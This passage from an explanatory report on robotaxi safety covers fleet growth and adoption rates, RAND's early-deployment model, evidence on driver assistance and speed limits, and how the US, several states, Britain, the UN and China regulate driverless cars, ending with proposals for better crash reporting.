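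If the same were true of robotaxis, they would save far fewer lives. Of every 100 miles Waymo's cars drive in California, about 52 carry a passenger. If half of those 52 miles replace human driving, the fleet removes 26 human miles. At a fifth of the human death rate, the fleet's 100 miles carry as much risk as 20 human miles. The net saving is the risk of only 6 human miles, compared with 80 if every automated mile replaced a human one. This is close to a worst case, but it shows that a large reduction in deaths per mile does not guarantee a large reduction in total deaths.

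### Why private cars change slowly

Even a feature that works well takes a long time to reach most cars, because people keep their old ones. The average American car or light truck was 12.8 years old in 2025, according to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025). Owners scrap about 4.5% of the 289 million vehicles in this fleet each year, and new registrations had just passed 16 million a year. If every new car sold from tomorrow drove itself, automated cars would still take 10 to 13 years to make up half the fleet. The lower figure assumes that owners scrap only older, human-driven cars, and the higher one that they scrap cars of all ages at the same rate. The share of miles would grow faster than the share of cars, since people drive newer cars more.

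In practice, manufacturers put a new feature in a few expensive models first. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an IIHS affiliate that studies insurance claims, has tracked this for years. Its *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) notes that a feature typically takes decades to reach most vehicles on the road. The table gives HLDI's estimates for older technology, as Automotive Fleet reported them.

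| Feature | Years to reach 25% of vehicles | Years to reach 50% | Years to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 16 | 20 | 34 |
| Side airbags | 10 | 15 | 31 |
| Antilock brakes | – | – | 31 |

HLDI has also forecast that 95% of registered vehicles will have a rear camera in 2039 and automatic emergency braking in 2045, according to Automotive Fleet. Federal mandates and safety ratings can speed up the spread of such features. But a camera is far cheaper and simpler than a system that drives the car, and manufacturers don't have to map a city before selling one there.

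The decades-long spread of private cars that need no human driver has barely begun. In July 2025, vehicles with little or no driver responsibility were generally available only through services in a few American cities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025).

### Robotaxis and the forecasts

A taxi fleet's share of miles can grow much faster than its share of vehicles, because each taxi drives more than a private car. Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars drive about 4 million miles a week. That is about 52,000 miles a year per car, compared with about 11,000 for a typical American vehicle. If nearly half of those miles are driven empty, each Waymo still carries passengers about 27,000 miles a year. At that rate, replacing 10% of American driving would take about 12 million robotaxis, compared with about 30 million private cars.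 Taxis also wear out sooner, so a company can introduce better sensors and brakes without waiting 12 years for owners to replace their cars.

Waymo plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). The company would pay for the expansion with $5 billion it had recently raised (*Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports*, Claims Journal, 2026). At the present mileage per car, 20,000 cars would do 0.03% of American driving. If their death rate were 80% lower and they did not add to total travel, they would prevent about nine deaths a year.

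What happens after that depends almost entirely on the growth rate.

| Growth after the end of 2027 | Year the fleet reaches 10% of US mileage |
|---|---|
| Fivefold every 14 months, as in the reported plan | 2032 |
| Doubling every year | 2036 |
| 50% a year | 2042 |

Waymo's rides in California, its biggest state, grew by 50% in the year to September 2026, which is closest to the slowest of these rates. The fastest rate would require 6.4 million cars by 2032, equal to about 40% of the new vehicles registered nationwide in a year. The service would also have to expand well beyond the dense districts where taxis make the most money. The 10% includes miles driven without passengers, so the service would replace a smaller share of human driving.

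Independent forecasts are more cautious. In 2025, Goldman Sachs analysts expected about 35,000 robotaxis in the United States in 2030. If Waymo meets its plan, it alone will have more than half that number three years before then, so this forecast may prove too low. Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, a Canadian research organisation, expects most of the safety benefits to arrive only when automated vehicles are common and affordable, probably between the 2040s and the 2060s. His dates fit the pace at which airbags and stability control spread. But those were features of private cars, and robotaxis could spread faster because a taxi company doesn't need to persuade anybody to buy a car.

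### Deploying early or waiting

If fleets take decades to change, a delay at the beginning could lead to many more deaths later. RAND's 2017 report *The Enemy of Good*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares allowing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

For each policy, Kalra and Groves's model adds up deaths year by year as automated cars take over more driving and become safer. Nobody knew how soon the cars would be ready, how quickly people would adopt them or how fast they would improve, so the researchers varied all three across 500 scenarios, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*. Over 15 years, early deployment saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of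 thousands” of lives* reports that over 30 years it did so in every comparison. In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose deaths would otherwise stay at 36,640 a year, and automated cars take over another 2% of all driving each year once they are allowed. They start 10% safer than people and gain five percentage points a year, until they are 90% safer in year 16. Over 30 years, deploying them at once prevents about 272,000 deaths. Waiting until year 16 prevents only 65,000, because the safer cars then have just 14 years to spread. This comparison favors waiting, since it assumes the cars would improve just as fast without being used by the public.

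A bad crash early on could turn the public against the technology, which is the usual objection to early deployment. In the simple calculation, if a backlash halved the speed of adoption, early deployment would still prevent 136,000 deaths in 30 years. Waiting would prevent more deaths over that period only if adoption fell to about a quarter of its original speed. The objection is stronger over a longer period. If adoption stayed at half speed permanently, waiting would have prevented nearly as many deaths as early deployment after 50 years, and more soon afterwards.

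So far, the failures have mostly damaged the companies responsible. The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco helped end Uber's and Cruise's programmes. But Waymo's driverless mileage in San Francisco rose from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024, according to figures in the study by Teoh and colleagues, even though Cruise's crash happened there in the middle of that period. A disaster involving Waymo might have a larger effect, because no other American company could quickly replace its service.

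In practice, it would also be hard to know when a car is 10% safer. By RAND's formula for test miles, a company would need to drive about 51 billion miles to show a 10% reduction in deaths, which would take Waymo's present fleet about 245 years. A regulator applying the 10% policy could therefore approve a car that was more dangerous than human drivers. The regulator would discover the mistake sooner from injury crashes, but only once many of the cars were on the road. The model's result is a good argument against requiring cars to be nearly perfect, but a much weaker one for accepting a company's claim that its cars are slightly safer.

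Newer companies still face the choice RAND described, but Waymo may not. Its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, which would meet even the 75% policy's threshold if deaths have fallen by as much.

### What works in the meantime

Cities and carmakers can prevent many deaths without replacing the driver. Automatic emergency braking has some of the best evidence. IIHS found that cars with this feature and a forward collision warning had 50% fewer police-reported rear-end crashes than the same models without them. Versions that detect pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by about 27%, but IIHS found no benefit on unlit roads at night. This is a serious gap because about three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. According to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), tests by AAA, the motoring organisation, showed improvement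 at night by 2025, though some models still did much better than others.

Several features together seem to work better than one. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) compared insurance claims for six bundles of features, and the benefits grew as Mazda combined and updated them, according to Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026). Most claims are for damage rather than deaths, but a forecast by Naumann and colleagues (2023) for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated that driver assistance could prevent nearly 250,000 deaths in the United States between 2021 and 2050. That is similar to the 272,000 in the simple calculation for early automated cars, and dealers already sell the driver assistance technology.

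Speed assistance reads the speed limit from signs or a map and warns the driver or holds back the accelerator. The European Union has required a version of it in all new cars since July 2024, but drivers can override it or switch it off. When New York City fitted a stronger version to some of its own vehicles, the time drivers spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 64%, according to a federal evaluation. That figure measures speeding, not crashes, and city employees who know their employer is monitoring them may respond differently from private owners.

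Lower speed limits have a longer record, particularly where engineers also change the street. Grundy and colleagues (2009) studied 20 years of casualties in London, where 20-mph zones usually included speed humps or similar measures. After allowing for the general decline across the city, they found that casualties in the zones fell by about 42%. They found no sign that the crashes had moved to neighbouring streets.

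Helsinki, a city of about 690,000 people, went a year without a traffic death, from July 2024 to July 2025. At the American death rate, a city that size would have about 74 deaths a year, although dense American cities, where rates are generally lower, would be a fairer comparison. More than half of Helsinki's streets have a limit of 30 km/h (19 mph), and officials also credit street design, cameras and good public transport. Luck played some part, since a city that averages three deaths a year would have none in about one year out of 20. But luck cannot explain the size of the decline from about 30 deaths a year in the late 1980s.

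Emergency braking spreads only as people replace their cars, while a city can change a speed limit within months, and the new limit applies to every car on the street. IIHS president David Harkey told Axios that the United States needs better infrastructure for pedestrians and cyclists, and new policies on speeding and drunk driving, as well as better cars.

### The weak case for Level 2

There is only weak evidence that Level 2 systems prevent more crashes than emergency braking alone, even though they also steer. In 2024, IIHS and HLDI compared Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation and found no convincing evidence that it prevented crashes beyond those the cars' crash-avoidance features already prevented. Harkey described partial automation as a convenience, like heated seats.

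The extra benefit might be small because cars with Level 2 systems nearly always have emergency braking too, which works whether or not the driver has switched on the steering. Drivers also mostly use Level 2 on motorways, where crashes per mile are already rare. The steering may prevent some drifting out of lane, but a driver who trusts it may also look away, as Uber's operator did in Tempe. Tesla's much more favourable figures for its supervised system aren't conclusive, because owners choose when to use it.

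A small benefit could still exist. Insurance records usually show which features a car has, but not whether the driver was using them at the time of a crash. If people switch a system on for a tenth of their miles, a 30% reduction in crashes during those miles would lower the car's total crashes by only 3%. To find an effect that small, researchers would need the mileage with the system on and off, on the same kinds of road.

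### Countries without driverless cars

If automated cars did 10% of American driving with an 80% lower death rate, they would save 2,900 lives a year, equal to about 0.25% of the world's road deaths. The United States and China together account for roughly a quarter of that total, and most places in both countries have no driverless service. In most of the countries where the other three-quarters of deaths occur, nobody can hail a driverless car.

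The technology may also suit those countries less well. Nearly a third of the people killed on the world's roads were on motorcycles. An automated car could avoid hitting a motorcyclist but could not prevent a crash between a motorcycle and a human-driven truck. Robotaxi companies also have reason to begin in rich cities, where fares are high enough to pay for the cars, maps and remote staff. A helmet is much cheaper and lowers a motorcyclist's risk of dying in a crash by about 42%, according to a Cochrane review.

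## Rules for putting driverless cars on public roads

A government can examine a driverless car before it carries anyone, or it can let the company decide when the car is ready and step in itself if something goes wrong. Requiring approval first can keep a dangerous car off the road, but officials have to decide on limited evidence, because no company can prove a low death rate by testing. Stepping in later lets officials use evidence from real service, but a fault may hurt people before anyone finds it. Most governments combine the two approaches.

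| System | Who permits a driverless service | What the company must show | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | Nobody; the manufacturer certifies its own vehicle | The vehicle meets equipment and crash-protection standards | NHTSA, through recalls |
| California | The Department of Motor Vehicles, and the Public Utilities Commission for passenger service | Staged testing and a safety case | Either agency, by suspending its permit |
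| Texas | The Department of Motor Vehicles | A signed statement that the cars meet the state's conditions | The department, by suspending its authorisation |
| Britain, under its 2024 Act | The transport secretary | The car is as safe as a careful and competent driver | The transport secretary |
| Draft UN regulation | The approval authority of each country that applies it | A safety case, an audit and tests | The approval authority |
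| China | National ministries for car models, cities for services | Testing on the roads the company wants to use | The ministries or the city |

### Self-certification and the Cybercab

American manufacturers can sell a car without federal approval. They certify that it meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA checks compliance afterwards, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and how well the car protects people in a crash. They do not cover how well software drives, so a manufacturer that adds an automated driving system to an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals can comply without showing NHTSA how well the system drives.

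If the system is defective, NHTSA can press the company to recall it and order a recall if the company refuses. But the agency has to investigate first, and the company can contest the order.

Some of the standards assume a human driver. A company whose car has no brake pedal can ask NHTSA for an exemption from the rule requiring one, or decide for itself that the rule does not apply to a car nobody drives. NHTSA approved Zoox's petition for an exemption in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Tesla certified the Cybercab itself, and in an inquiry opened on 3 September (AQ26002), NHTSA is considering how far that certification depended on treating some standards as inapplicable.

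An exemption can hold back a company that wants to grow quickly, because it lasts two years and federal law limits it to 2,500 vehicles a year. Techdirt quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, as saying the agency had made clear through the Zoox case that it expects developers to seek exemptions.

NHTSA then ordered Tesla to answer its questions under oath, with $139 million at stake (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). According to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026), Tesla replied to all 21 questions, but the public version of its reply contains no information. Outsiders therefore can't judge Tesla's reasoning.

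The dispute over pedals may not last. In June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA has begun eight such rulemakings, but the existing standards apply until it finishes them. A driverless car has no use for mirrors, so Tesla may lose the legal argument even if its passengers were never in extra danger, and winning it would not show that the Cybercab drives safely.

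### The crash-reporting order

NHTSA issued its crash-reporting order in June 2021, mainly to find defects that might need a recall. At first, companies had to report any physical contact involving an automated driving system. The third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, set a $1,000 reporting minimum for crashes that only damage property and gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes.

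The new threshold is close to the one many states use for police reports, so researchers have fewer trivial contacts to remove. However, raw counts from before and after the change cannot be compared. Teoh and colleagues judged 78% of the crashes in their sample too minor for a reasonable person to report. If the new threshold excluded the same crashes, a company's count would have fallen by more than three-quarters without its cars becoming any safer. The amendment also does not address crashes that human drivers fail to report.

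### Plans in Washington

NHTSA also wants to test how automated cars drive. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would first ask the public which "behavioral competencies" a car should have, and hoped to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget's published regulatory agenda describes the tests as objective, practicable and repeatable.

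Morrison wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a car passes. That would make the rules easier to enforce, but a company that knows the test in advance can tune its software to pass it. Repeatable tests are also better at checking for known hazards than at finding new ones, such as the Waymo that moved off when something briefly hid a police officer from view.

Congress has been considering the SELF DRIVE Act, which would require a manufacturer to prepare a safety case, an argument that its system is safe, for each version before selling it. The Department of Transportation would have until 30 September 2027 to write the detailed rule, according to PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*. The bill would also override state laws on automated vehicles and allow cars without manual controls, as Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*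 (2026) reported. A House subcommittee approved it by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, according to Coyle (2026).

A bill for trucks did much better. The House transportation committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act by 62 votes to 2 in May, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Despite that title, the full House had not voted. The bill would require a safety case showing that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. A person would still have to be on board when the vehicle carries mainly children, or hazardous materials that require warning placards. Time spent monitoring a truck remotely would count towards legal limits on driving hours. In July the committee's chairman expected no vote in the full House until after the August recess, according to *Graves* (Ogozalek, 2026).

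Even if Congress passes such a law, NHTSA may take years to carry it out. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered the agency to write 22 rules. By 2022 NHTSA had completed six, all late, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). Its staff shrank from 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. If a federal law overrode state rules before NHTSA had written its replacements, companies could face less supervision than they do now.

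### California and the lighter states

California can act faster than NHTSA because companies need the state's permission to operate there. The state removed freeways from Waymo's permit two days after the last closed-lane incidents, without having to prove that the software had a defect.

Texas long required much less than California. Under a new law, companies need the state's authorisation to run cars without a driver (ABC13 Houston, *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles*, June 2026). They qualify largely by certifying that the cars can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails, and by giving emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicles. Texas does not require California's stages of testing, but it can now suspend a company's authorisation, which gives it some of California's power to respond quickly.

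A Washington, DC, council member proposed limiting each operator to 200 vehicles (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). The bill would also have let officials limit remote operators' hours and set how many cars each could handle. It stalled in committee on 16 November amid questions about jobs and safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*).

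A cap of that size would still let a city see a large difference in injury crashes within a year. At Waymo's present mileage per car, 200 cars would drive about 10 million miles a year. Human drivers would have about 39 injury crashes over that distance by Waymo's benchmark, and Waymo's cars would have about seven. The cap would limit the harm if the cars turned out to be worse than expected, but it would also delay any benefit if they were safer.

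### What became of the Tempe recommendations

After the Uber crash, the NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to require and assess safety reports from companies testing automated cars. NHTSA did neither and continued to rely on voluntary reports. In January 2025 it proposed a voluntary programme of federal review, and in July 2026 it was still preparing to ask the public how to assess automated driving. The crash-reporting order is mandatory, but it produces information only after a crash.

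Arizona did not adopt the application process that the NTSB recommended. In 2021 it wrote its existing approach into law. Under that approach, companies file a statement and a plan for dealing with the police before running cars without a driver.

The NTSB also asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members run the states' licensing agencies, to tell the states about the Tempe crash and encourage them to adopt the same application process. The association's guidelines recommend permits for testing, but it cannot make states follow them. A company can still choose a state with few requirements, as Uber did when it moved its cars from California to Arizona.

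### Britain, the United Nations and China

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The government must also publish safety principles designed to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer overall than they would be without those cars.

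The Act makes a named company responsible for how an authorised car drives, and requires a licensed operator for any service that runs with nobody in charge on board. Ministers can suspend an authorisation, and a company that withholds safety information or gives false information can face prosecution. Inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame, much as the NTSB does.

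Most of this system is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the government brought forward the first small passenger pilots to spring 2026, and aimed to put the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. In December 2025 it began consulting on the detailed rules. The "careful and competent" standard has no numerical threshold, so companies will not know exactly how strict it is until officials start applying it.

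An older UN rule, Regulation 157, shows how to make such a phrase measurable. It covers cars that drive themselves on motorways but may ask a human to take over. In the regulation's model, when another vehicle cuts in, a competent driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The automated car must avoid any collision that this driver could have avoided. Like Waymo's model of an attentive driver, this model covers only the response to a sudden conflict.

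The UN's newer draft covers automated driving in general. Its working party on automated vehicles approved the text early in 2026 and sent it to the UN's vehicle regulations forum for a vote in June. A company would have to present a safety case, let auditors examine how it manages safety, pass track and road tests, and keep reporting on its cars after approval. Countries that use UN approvals can accept approvals from one another, so a weak review in one country could affect several. The United States doesn't use this system.

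In China, national ministries decide which models manufacturers may sell, and cities decide where companies may test and carry passengers. Under national rules from 2021, a company that wants to carry passengers in a trial must first test on the same roads for 240 hours or 1,000 km (620 miles), without a traffic violation or a crash for which it was responsible. Over that distance, a car has a 0.06% chance of meeting a hazard that occurs once in a million miles.

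The Chinese rules are stricter about remote staff. Transport ministry guidelines from 2023 allow a driverless taxi service to use remote safety operators if it has at least one for every three cars. Waymo had one remote worker on duty for every 43 cars in February 2026, though the jobs may differ. A minimum ratio would help when many cars need attention at once, as in the San Francisco power cut, but it would keep the service expensive even if the cars improved.

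### Which standard a car should meet

These regulatory systems define "safe enough" differently. A regulator can compare a fleet with the average driver, compare it with a careful driver, or ask for a safety case and have experts look for gaps. The truck bill requires a safety case showing that the truck is as safe as a human-driven one, but doesn't specify whether the human is an average or a careful driver.

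An invented example shows how the choice can change the result.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Average driver | Careful driver | Automated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside schools at drop-off time | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| All other driving | 3.70 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| Total | 3.77 | 2.00 | 0.75 |

The automated car has 80% fewer injury crashes than the average driver, so it easily passes the first standard. It also has fewer injury crashes overall than the careful driver. But outside schools it crashes five times as often as the careful driver, so it would fail if the regulator applied the careful-driver standard to each situation separately. The problem would be hard to see in the crash record, because the fleet would have only one such crash in 10 million miles.

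Experts reading the company's safety case might notice that it allows the car to pass waiting traffic outside a school at full speed. They could then reject the safety case, or approve the car only if it avoids streets near schools at drop-off time. They could also overlook the problem, particularly if the company had not considered it. They might also accept a well-written safety case from a company whose cars have never driven without a human driver, although nobody could yet say how those cars compare with human drivers.

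A safety case is most useful before a service starts, when regulators have little else to judge. Once a fleet has driven tens of millions of miles, its crash rate is better evidence of its overall effect on safety, but regulators still need the careful-driver standard for dangerous situations that are too rare to affect that rate.

### Better crash data

Comparing any fleet with human drivers requires data that NHTSA does not collect. Teoh and colleagues sorted through the federal reports by hand and then proposed several changes.

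| Problem | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Most companies publish little or no mileage | Mandatory mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles separate |
| The 1,692 reports covered only 977 incidents | One record per crash, or a label on the most complete report |
| Injury categories differ from those in police data | The KABCO scale, which runs from K (killed) to O (no injury) |
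| "Minor damage" can mean almost anything | Standard codes, such as for a scratched or deformed bumper |
| Companies redact some accounts completely | A ban on complete redaction |
| Remote driving and remote assistance share a code | Separate codes, and a record of who or what was driving just before impact |

Mileage data would make the biggest difference. Monthly figures could also quickly reveal a bad software release in a fleet the size of Waymo's, but a company driving a million miles a month would need several months of figures to detect one.

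The crash number in the database also needs changing, because it identifies a company's report instead of the crash. This matters when two automated vehicles collide, as pairs of Cruise cars did in April and May 2023. Such collisions will probably become more common as fleets grow.

Companies already know how far their cars drive, so reporting it should be easy. NHTSA rewrote the order in 2025 without waiting for Congress, and could probably make many of these changes the same way. The SELF DRIVE Act would also create a national database of crashes and mileage, according to PolicySoup's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*. The truck bill instead calls for a study of whether current reporting is adequate.

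To find faults like the school bus one before a child is hurt, regulators would also need companies to report serious traffic violations.
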